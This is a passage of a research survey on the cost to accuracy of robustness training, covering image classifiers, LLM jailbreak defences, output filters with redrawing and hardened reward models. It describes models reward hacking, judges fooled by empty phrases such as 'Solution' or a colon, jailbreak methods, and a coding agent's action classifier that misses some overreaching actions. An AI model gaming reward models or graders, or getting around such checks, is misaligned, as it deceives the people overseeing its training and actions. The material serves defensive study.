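The stripes and the weak features both rely on classes that are very close together or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images are like that. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, about seven times the 0.031 change that researchers usually allow an attacker. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the closest images from different classes were 0.094 apart, three times the limit, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

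If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It can assign each image to the class with the nearest member, because changing an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in image classification.

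This argument relies on an ideal classifier that requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, but a training set doesn't contain that information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn. In the tasks it constructs, one feature reveals the class, so a learner easily reaches 100% accuracy on clean inputs, but an attacker can flip that feature. Other features also determine the class and resist attack, but the rule connecting them to the class varies from task to task. Averaged over these tasks, every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%.

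Yang and colleagues accept that finding the classifier is a separate problem from proving that it exists, and their experiments suggest that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. That gap was 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training, and it rose to 50 points under attack. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least some of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

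### How correct training examples can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse, even when a perfect model exists. In a small version of their argument, a model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of two measurements. The true weights are 1 and 0, so only the first measurement matters. If the training data contain no information about either weight, training that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data will set both to 0.

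Adding an example in which both measurements are 1 and the correct outcome is 1 changes the smallest weights that fit to 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is further away. If the second measurement has a variance of 9 in ordinary inputs and the first has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. Adversarial training adds altered examples in the same way, and fitting them can distort predictions on other inputs when there are too few data to determine the rest of the model.

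If this explanation is right, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between adversarial and ordinary training did shrink as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues saw an apparently opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy with very few images, particularly on MNIST, but lowered it as they added more. Both results may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues that, against weak attacks, the gap can first grow with more data and then shrink to nothing, though it never closes if attacks are strong enough to change the right answer.

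The extra data don't need human labels. Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues tested, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a new classifier on both sets.

For a simple linear model without noise, adding unlabelled data to robust training provably improves robustness without reducing clean performance. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images cut the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. However, unlabelled images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training from 95.2% to 96.4%, so when both methods used the same data, the robust model was still 4.6 points less accurate on clean images.

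### The early image results

The table shows clean and robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In all of them, the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. The networks and attacks differ, so comparisons are fairer within a study than between studies.

| Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% |
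| | Half ordinary, half attacked images | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| | Attacked images only | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| | TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| | Adversarial with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| | TRADES with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

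In these experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 8 to 13 points, and the classifiers still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Better methods improved accuracy on both kinds of image, but none was as accurate on ordinary images as standard training.

The loss depends heavily on what the attacker may do. When Tsipras and colleagues limited the attacker to a quarter of the usual pixel change, training on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on rotated and shifted photographs, using whichever of ten versions of each photograph the network handled worst. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Ordinary photographs are often slightly tilted or off-centre, so training on these changes probably helps with ordinary images too.

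### From pixels to sentences

The pixel experiments limit changes to the image so that the right answer stays the same. But *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that researchers in that field almost always let the attacker use any input. This makes it hard to say what counts as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage will produce harmful text but reveals no interesting weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that some researchers have begun to add limits, such as requiring the attack to be fluent text.

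Another option is to vary the wording of a request while keeping its meaning fixed. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a harmful request disguised so that the model doesn't refuse it, with the intent unchanged. It trains a model to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one, using 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them. This resembles the second term in TRADES, which compares a model's outputs on original and altered inputs. But nobody can search every way of wording a request, whereas an algorithm can search a small range of pixel values fairly thoroughly.

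Of the three explanations, Yang and colleagues' argument applies least well to text, because it requires classes to be far apart compared with the changes an attacker can make. Changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and a complete rewrite can leave the intent the same. Some harmful and harmless requests are identical, as with the pharmacologist and the poisoner. The other two explanations can still apply, since a text classifier can also rely on weak features or have too few examples. Some loss of accuracy is therefore plausible, but the figures for image classifiers are a poor guide to its size.

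A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and altering those numbers is closely equivalent to altering the pixels of an image. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes such alterations and trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite them. This takes much less computing than searching for words that would fool the model, though the altered numbers needn't correspond to any real text. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such methods protect the area around the training prompts but miss natural rewordings, such as putting the request in the past tense or in another language.

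### What language models lose

Most recent experiments train the chat model itself to resist attacks, so a false positive is the model refusing a harmless prompt. Hu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it answered, and the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five attacks worked. MixAT combines CAT with attacks made of real text. DAT, which Hu and colleagues developed, applies CAT to varied prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts likely to produce it.

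| Model and training | MMLU accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests that some attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 63.8% | 66.0% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 63.7% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 61.2% | 45.6% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 63.9% | 46.4% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 78.9% | 74.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 78.7% | 54.4% | 93% |
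| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 77.8% | 38.8% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 77.3% | 46.4% | 18% |

The training lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 2.6 points, but it lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts that were answered by 20 to 36 points. MMLU's exam questions seldom look dangerous, so a developer who tested only for lost capability would conclude that the training had done little harm. XSTest exaggerates the problem, because its harmless prompts are much easier to mistake for dangerous ones than ordinary prompts are.

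The CAT rows show that a developer can lose accuracy on ordinary inputs and still gain little protection. On Llama3-8B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for strings of tokens that break the model, from 39% to 4%, but prompts from the diffusion model still worked 88% of the time. Testing with weak attacks hides such failures. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that adversarial training of a retrieval model, which scores how well texts match a query, seemed to help much more when the attack had a small computing budget than when it had a large one.

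A comparison of 21 language models also suggests that refusing more often doesn't guarantee safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The 21 models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't rule out a tradeoff within a single model.

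Hu and colleagues varied their training settings on Llama3-8B, including the number of attack steps and the weight of a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on ordinary conversations. Settings that made the model answer more harmless prompts generally made it less robust, a tradeoff similar to the one λ controls in TRADES. DAT had a better tradeoff than the older methods. When tuned to answer nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was about as robust to the diffusion-written prompts as they were.

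The loss can be much smaller. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. It reports large gains in safety, slightly fewer answers to harmless prompts and minimal loss of general ability. *AdvChain* (2025) trained reasoning models on examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and then recovers, including some that begin to hesitate over a harmless request. These models refused far fewer harmless prompts than models with conventional safety training, and the changes in their mathematics and coding scores ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.0.

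*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that separate text classifiers kept or improved their clean accuracy during adversarial training against GCG. When the training used a random-token attack, clean accuracy stayed above 80% on every task. The strings these attacks produce rarely appear in ordinary messages, so a classifier can probably learn to resist them without losing accuracy on those messages. Attacks disguised as fluent text are harder to resist because harmless users write fluent text too.

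### Which training choices reduce the loss

Over-refusal after adversarial training can concentrate in particular kinds of request. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained against an automated attacker answered more than 60% of XSTest's harmless prompts in factual categories, but only 24% of the 25 prompts with figurative language. It also refused more than 70% of the harmless prompts that involved fictional characters' privacy or the setting of a game or story. Jailbreaks often use fiction and role-play, so the model had learned to treat these as warning signs. Adversarial training seems to have added a weak feature here, whereas it removes such features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. *CHASE* presents the over-refusal as a tradeoff for robustness to attacks, though people who write fiction might not find that tradeoff reasonable.

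If fiction appears in the training data mainly alongside harm, one remedy is to add harmless fiction. *DARWIN* (2026) uses this approach for a guard model by including disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, in its adversarial training. *CAPTURE* (2025) does something similar for prompt injection by training on 339 harmless prompts that contain common trigger words.

It is less clear that such fixes work on real traffic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that NotInject's harmless prompts were built around trigger words, so strong results on them may not carry over to the variety of requests users send. The paper also found no published method that had eliminated false positives on harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

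Training on more effective attacks can also improve the trade-off between robustness and answering harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request and compared training on the 16 most effective with training on the 16 least effective. When the share of harmless prompts answered was the same, training on the most effective prompts gave 78% robustness to attacks written by a diffusion model, compared with 39% for the least effective. Increasing the number of effective prompts from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered stayed at about 40%.

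Most methods also include a way to stop the model from refusing everything. CAT trains on ordinary conversations alongside the attacks, while a related method, CAPO, penalises drift from the original model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) tested both with WARDEN, which adds weight to the attacks a model currently handles worst. On Llama3-8B, one version of WARDEN with CAT reduced the average attack success rate from 5% to zero, but the model answered only 26 of 40 simple harmless queries. With a second version, which differed only in how it set the extra weight, the model answered all 40, but the attack success rate was 4.5%.

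Neither safeguard was reliable. The fall to 26 happened even though CAT trained on ordinary conversations. With CAPO, Zephyr-7B answered 39 of the 40 queries before the researchers added WARDEN and 19 or 22 afterwards, depending on the version. Mistral-7B still answered 38 after the same change. A difference of one or two queries out of 40 means little, but drops this large are real. MMLU would not have revealed them, since the Llama3-8B model that refused 14 harmless queries scored 63.6% and the one that refused none scored 64.0%.

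## What strict filtering does to output quality when the system can try again

A system that can replace a rejected draft can use a much stricter filter than one that has to refuse the user. The main evidence is the story-writing experiment that Ziegler and colleagues ran in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This early work used models that were small even then, and the task was unusually forgiving.

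### The story experiment

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction wrote the sentences, and a classifier about a ninth of its size checked them. Without the classifier, about 2.4% of the sentences introduced an injury.

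The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and its continuation. The three rounds of attacks added 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 machine paraphrases, and 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with the word-replacement tool. In each round the researchers removed as many ordinary snippets as they added, so that later classifiers wouldn't benefit simply from having more data.

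To set the threshold, the researchers had raters compare pairs of sentences written for the same prompt, counting a tie as half a win for each. They used these comparisons to estimate how often people would prefer the filtered output at each possible threshold, where 50% means no loss in quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%. The system therefore rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. The quality figures below come from a later direct comparison on 5,000 prompts.

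| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless sentences rejected | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Filtered output preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no attacks | 0.174% | 25.5% | 2 | 49.3% |
| With hand-written attacks | 0.208% | 27.0% | 3 | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 0.174% | 27.8% | 2 | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 0.18% | 24.5% | 2 | 49.4% |

The final classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet raters preferred the filtered output 49.4% of the time. The margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the true drop from 50% could be from zero to a little over one point.

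The threshold caused these rejections, not the adversarial training. The baseline was trained without any attacks and still rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences, compared with 24.5% for the final classifier. The ROC curves of the four classifiers also look similar at less strict thresholds. After adversarial training, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a sentence that fooled the classifier. But the test could not have detected a modest change in the miss rate on ordinary text, because two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%.

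Under the threshold rule given earlier, a threshold of 0.0018 makes sense if the scores are calibrated and a miss is about 550 times as bad as a false positive. These scores weren't calibrated. The researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times in the training data and treated "unsure" labels as injuries, both of which push scores up. Correcting for a fivefold repetition alone would raise the ratio to about 2,800 to 1. Nobody picked such a ratio in advance, but it isn't absurd when a false positive only means that the system has to write another sentence.

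The team later concluded that they had fallen well short of their goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that their original announcement was too positive. Using the attack tools, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. In another follow-up, the classifier scored more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks below 0.5, although most of them did contain injuries. The system's ability to catch such attacks therefore came mostly from the strict threshold. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. They didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because they could think of several mistakes in how they had carried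 it out.

### Why the quality held up

If the classifier rejects each draft with probability r, and drafts are independent, the system needs an average of 1/(1 − r) drafts to get one accepted. When r is 25%, that is 1.33 drafts. The user sees only the accepted draft, which is usually about as good as any rejected draft it replaced.

The average rejection rate isn't enough to predict the result, because some prompts are much harder than others. Ziegler and colleagues' classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of the drafts the system wrote while trying to get one accepted. Rejections must have been concentrated on certain prompts, probably ones with a fight already under way, and each of those prompts took many drafts.

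The invented cases below all have an average rejection rate of 25%. The system stops after 100 rejected drafts and outputs nothing, as it did in the experiment.

| How the rejections are spread | Drafts per prompt | Share of all drafts rejected | Prompts left with no output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of drafts on every prompt | 1.3 | 25% | None |
| 10% on four prompts in five, 85% on the rest | 2.2 | 55% | Almost none |
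| None on three prompts in four, all on the rest | 25.8 | 97% | 25% |

When rejections are spread evenly across prompts, the filter barely lowers output quality. When a quarter of prompts always fail, a quarter of users get nothing, and the preference rate falls to 37.5% if a missing output counts as a loss. The experiment's result fell between these two cases, much closer to the first. Missing outputs did count as losses there, so if accepted sentences were as good as unfiltered ones, the preference rate of 49.4% means that at most about 1.2% of prompts ended with no output.

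The filter's main drawback was the extra computing it required. With 50–60% of sentences rejected, the generator wrote 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one accepted, which is 100% to 150% more work, not counting the computing needed to run the classifier.

The raters may also have missed a loss of variety. All four classifiers rejected a harmless sentence in which a boy who has just cut himself says it doesn't hurt and keeps practising. Someone rating one sentence at a time wouldn't notice if every fight scene ended peacefully, but a war novelist would.

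### More drafts, more chances to miss

Redrawing rejected drafts also exposes users to harmful output more often than refusing does. For a given prompt, let a be the probability that a draft is harmless and the classifier accepts it, and m the probability that a draft is harmful and the classifier accepts it. If the system refuses when the first draft is rejected, the user sees something harmful with probability m. If it keeps writing until a draft is accepted, that probability is m/(a + m).

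Suppose 80% of drafts for a battle scene contain an injury, and the classifier misses one injury in 1,000 and rejects 85% of harmless drafts. Then 0.08% of all drafts contain an injury and pass (m), and 3% are harmless and pass (a). If the system retries until a draft passes, 2.6% of final outputs contain an injury, compared with 0.08% if it gives up after the first rejection.

Ziegler and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how often the filtered system would fail. If the classifier accepted one draft in ten for some prompt, they counted a miss on that prompt ten times. They estimated 3.0 injuries per 100,000 outputs for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier, compared with about 2,400 without a filter. The confidence intervals are 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, so there is no sign that adversarial training changed the rate. These prompts came from ordinary stories, but an attacker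 would look for prompts like the battle scene, where nearly every draft is harmful.

### Refusing and replacing with the same detector

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares refusing to answer with replacing the unsafe part of the answer when a system is under attack. To save time, a small model drafts the answer in short segments and a large model checks them, while a probe on the large model scores each segment for safety. One version refuses as soon as the probe flags a segment. The full version deletes the flagged segment, inserts an instruction to check for harm and refuse if there is any, has the small model write 20 alternatives, and keeps the one the probe rates safest. The results below are for Qwen3-32B as the large model, averaged over seven kinds of attack.

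| Response to a flagged segment | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1% | 65% |
| Refuse at once | 73% | 1% |
| Instruction and one new draft | 8% | 27% |
| 20 new drafts, no instruction | 6% | 44% |
| Instruction and 20 new drafts | 10% | 7% |

With the same probe and threshold, replacing flagged segments instead of refusing cut over-refusal from 73% to 10% but raised the attack success rate from 1% to 7%. On a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, over-refusal fell from 64% to 12% and attack success rose from 2% to 7%. A probe that causes refusals on most of XSTest's harmless prompts is a poor one, so replacement had unusually many mistakes to correct.

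Generating new drafts alone did little against attacks. If a share p of drafts is safe, the chance that at least one of K drafts is safe is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 20 drafts, this is 99% when p is 20% but only 18% when p is 1%. A successful jailbreak makes safe drafts rare, and the inserted instruction makes them common again. When the request is harmful, a safe draft is usually a refusal.

When Ziegler and colleagues' system runs out of attempts, it outputs nothing. Xu and colleagues' system instead continues with the highest-scoring segment, which probably explains some of the attacks that got through. On harmless mathematics and science questions, Xu and colleagues' safety check slowed the system by about 4% on Qwen3-32B and had little effect on accuracy.

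A system can also redraw single tokens. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a probe to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and reject any next token that takes this estimate below a threshold c. They count a false positive whenever the filter would change an answer that was going to be safe anyway, even if the replacement is just as good. If the estimates are exact and the model answers a given prompt safely with probability p, they prove that this happens to at most the following share of safe answers:

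c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

With p at 90% and c at 0.2, the limit is 2.8%. It is this low because an answer that ends up safe seldom looks very likely to be unsafe along the way. Real probes make errors that break this guarantee, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

In one test, a filter with a threshold that let it alter up to 45% of safe answers raised the share of answers judged harmless from 84% to 93.5%. The answers that were already safe stayed about as helpful as before, whereas a chatbot that refused 45% of harmless requests would be useless. The safety gain may be somewhat overstated, because the same small language model labelled the probe's training data and judged the final answers.

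### When another draft doesn't help

Ziegler and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for writing other than stories. It is least likely to hold when a question has only one right answer, because a story can continue in thousands of acceptable ways. Suppose a nurse asks at what dose a drug becomes toxic. If the model is right in 90% of drafts, and the classifier rejects 95% of the correct drafts but only 5% of the wrong ones, 68% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Refusing would be better, because the nurse would know to look elsewhere.

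Redrawing can't help when the classifier blocks the request itself, because the user's words, and so the score, stay the same however many answers the system writes. The 25% of harmless sentences rejected in the story experiment therefore can't be compared with the share of requests that a product refuses. A user whose request is blocked can reword it, although an attacker would do the same. Redrawing is also harder for a product that shows its answer while still writing it, because the product would have to take back text that the user has already read.

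Deployed systems commonly replace a flagged answer with a refusal, according to *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025). Training the generator to write answers that are easier to classify can reduce these refusals. Rewarding it only for passing the filter tends to produce answers just below the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Ball and Haupt instead combine an ordinary helpfulness reward with a reward for answers far from the threshold on either side, so that safe answers are obviously safe and harmful ones are easy to catch.

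This training cut the average harmfulness score of a system built on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.19 to 0.04, counting the filter's refusals, with no significant change in helpfulness. But it depends on a good classifier. Training the same model on the filter's signal alone, with the much smaller ShieldGemma-2B as the filter, lowered the helpfulness score from 2.99 to 2.10. A model with only half a billion parameters, trained on a stronger filter's signal alone, learned to refuse almost everything.

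Long agent tasks, in which an AI system takes many actions in a row, are another hard case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. If false positives are independent, a task of 500 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one at that rate.

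When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer approach, so a false positive usually leads to one retry rather than ending the task. Retrying doesn't help if the task requires the blocked action, such as deleting old files that the user does want deleted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent therefore stops and asks the user, or shuts down if there is nobody to ask.

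Retrying also gives an overeager agent more chances to find a harmful action that the classifier will allow, though Anthropic tells the agent not to look for a way around a block. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users authorised. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but this figure doesn't separate false positives from correct blocks.

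## What hardening does to reward models and the systems trained on them

A system can recover from many of a filter's mistakes by writing a new draft, but a reward model's mistakes during training change the system itself. Hardening a reward model can therefore affect both how well it judges ordinary answers and how well the trained system performs, and it can improve one while worsening the other.

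### How optimisation magnifies errors

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how RLHF typically goes wrong. The reward model's scores keep rising as training continues, but quality as people would judge it rises at first and then falls, because the model being trained has begun to exploit mistakes in the scores. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. To study it without paying people to read every answer, they often treat the preferences of a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth and train smaller reward models on them.

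Random mistakes in a reward model do limited harm. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both vary between answers with a standard deviation of one point. If a system writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is about 3.3 points above average, but the answer's quality is only about 1.7 points above average. With a perfect reward model, the quality would be about 2.3 points above average. Mistakes that consistently favour some feature, such as length, are more dangerous, because training makes that feature more common whether or not it improves the answers.

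Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to such mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, identical except for their random seeds. On two tasks with human preference data, the models' accuracy varied by less than a percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Each model also scored its own top-ranked answers higher than the other models did. A hardening method could therefore leave benchmark accuracy unchanged and still have a large effect on the trained system.

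### Training on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues' attacks worked on some of the best reward models of early 2025. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, human judges agreed that the attacking model's answer was worse than the one it outscored. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

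Training on these attacks had little effect on ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, overall accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat and rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on harder chat. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark isn't an independent test, and differences this small may mean nothing.

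The effect on the trained system was clearer. The system trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, but its best quality was only slightly higher. A developer who can tell when quality peaks, and stops training there, would therefore gain much less from hardening than one who can't.

The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF. Each of the two rounds needed 192 hours to train the attacking model and 32 to retrain the reward model. The finished reward model takes no more computing power to run than an ordinary one. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the trained system worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them.

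*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a training run that collapsed. A language model was judging whether answers matched a reference solution, and the model being trained learned to write only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. The paper then tests ten such phrases and symbols, including a single colon and a blank space, on many judges. On average, Llama3-70B accepted 81% of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%.

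To fix this, they cut 20,000 worked solutions down to their first sentences, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fairest comparison is with a judge built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained only on the ordinary examples.

| Measure | Ordinary examples only | With 20,000 cut-off solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answers accepted, average | 1.1% | 0.1% |
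| Empty answers accepted, worst case | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell by half a point on one benchmark and rose on the harder one. Most of the robustness came from ordinary training as a judge, since the same model accepted 12.6% of the empty answers before that training.

Ten fixed phrases are a weak attack, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, describes an attack that searches a judge's own likely outputs for phrases that fool it. The attack raised the rate of wrong acceptances above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound, and more realistic phrases worked at most 58% of the time.

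Giving a judge more computing power isn't a reliable defence either. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the average acceptance of empty answers fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, took less computing and worked better in mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on one set of mathematics problems from 79% to 3%. The same change helped much less on general reasoning, where judges often need the question.

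### Training on reworded answers

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting everything in quotation marks. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did worse than guessing. To harden their own reward model, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training answer, then minimised:

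(score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The second term penalises the reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, and plays the same role as the second term in TRADES. With α set to 10, the results were:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, standard training | Original pairs, hardened | Altered pairs, standard training | Altered pairs, hardened |
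|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Hardening lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by 2 to 6 points. On the altered pairs, it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three categories but lowered it in safety, which the training data didn't specifically cover. Wu and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy drops when they alter the pairs. By that measure, the hardened model became more robust even on safety, where the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8, although it was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. A smaller drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model has improved.

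Some of the lost accuracy may have come from formatting cues rather than good judgment. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the result is always in a box in the better answer and under a heading in the worse one. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73% in one case. A reward model that stops relying on the box will score lower on the original benchmark without being any worse at mathematics.

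The systems that used the hardened reward model produced better answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, and also trained models on answers chosen this way. A language model judge preferred the hardened version's outputs in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge had also written the paraphrases for the training data, which might have biased the result slightly, but this is still good evidence that a reward model can lose several points on a benchmark and become more useful.

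The three studies suggest that teaching a reward model to reject gibberish or empty phrases sacrifices little accuracy, because good answers rarely look like that. Requiring equal scores for all paraphrases sacrifices more, since some paraphrases are worse written. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* uses a looser rule for several of its attacks, penalising the reward model only when a corrupted text scores higher than the original. It reports better accuracy on ordinary tasks and less reward hacking in RLHF. However, all the training strengths it tested had to outperform no adversarial training on ordinary held-out data, so it had already excluded settings that would have done noticeable damage.

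Developers may be able to make a reward model more robust without retraining it. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its internal activations. *HARVE* (2026) compares the activations for good answers with those for matched answers that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the weights in that sum. In tests on eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved the models' general accuracy.

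### Pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. The models have usually learned from the same data, so they tend to agree about familiar answers and disagree about strange ones. One common rule is:

score = mean − λ × disagreement

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Coste and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the scores, while Eisenstein and colleagues use the standard deviation. A stricter alternative, the worst-member rule, uses only the lowest score.

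Suppose three reward models score a routine answer 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69, and an unusual but good answer 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65. In the table, disagreement is the standard deviation of the three scores.

| Rule | Routine answer | Unusual answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.80 | Unusual |
| Mean − 0.5 × disagreement | 0.70 | 0.74 | Unusual |
| Mean − 1 × disagreement | 0.69 | 0.68 | Routine |
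| Worst member | 0.69 | 0.65 | Routine |

The preference switches when λ is about 0.9. If disagreement were measured as the variance instead, the preference would switch only at about 6.7, so values of λ from different studies aren't comparable.

The worst-member rule also requires the models' scores to share a common zero point. Because only differences between scores matter in training, one model might score every answer to a prompt a point lower than the others. It would then always be the worst member, and the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

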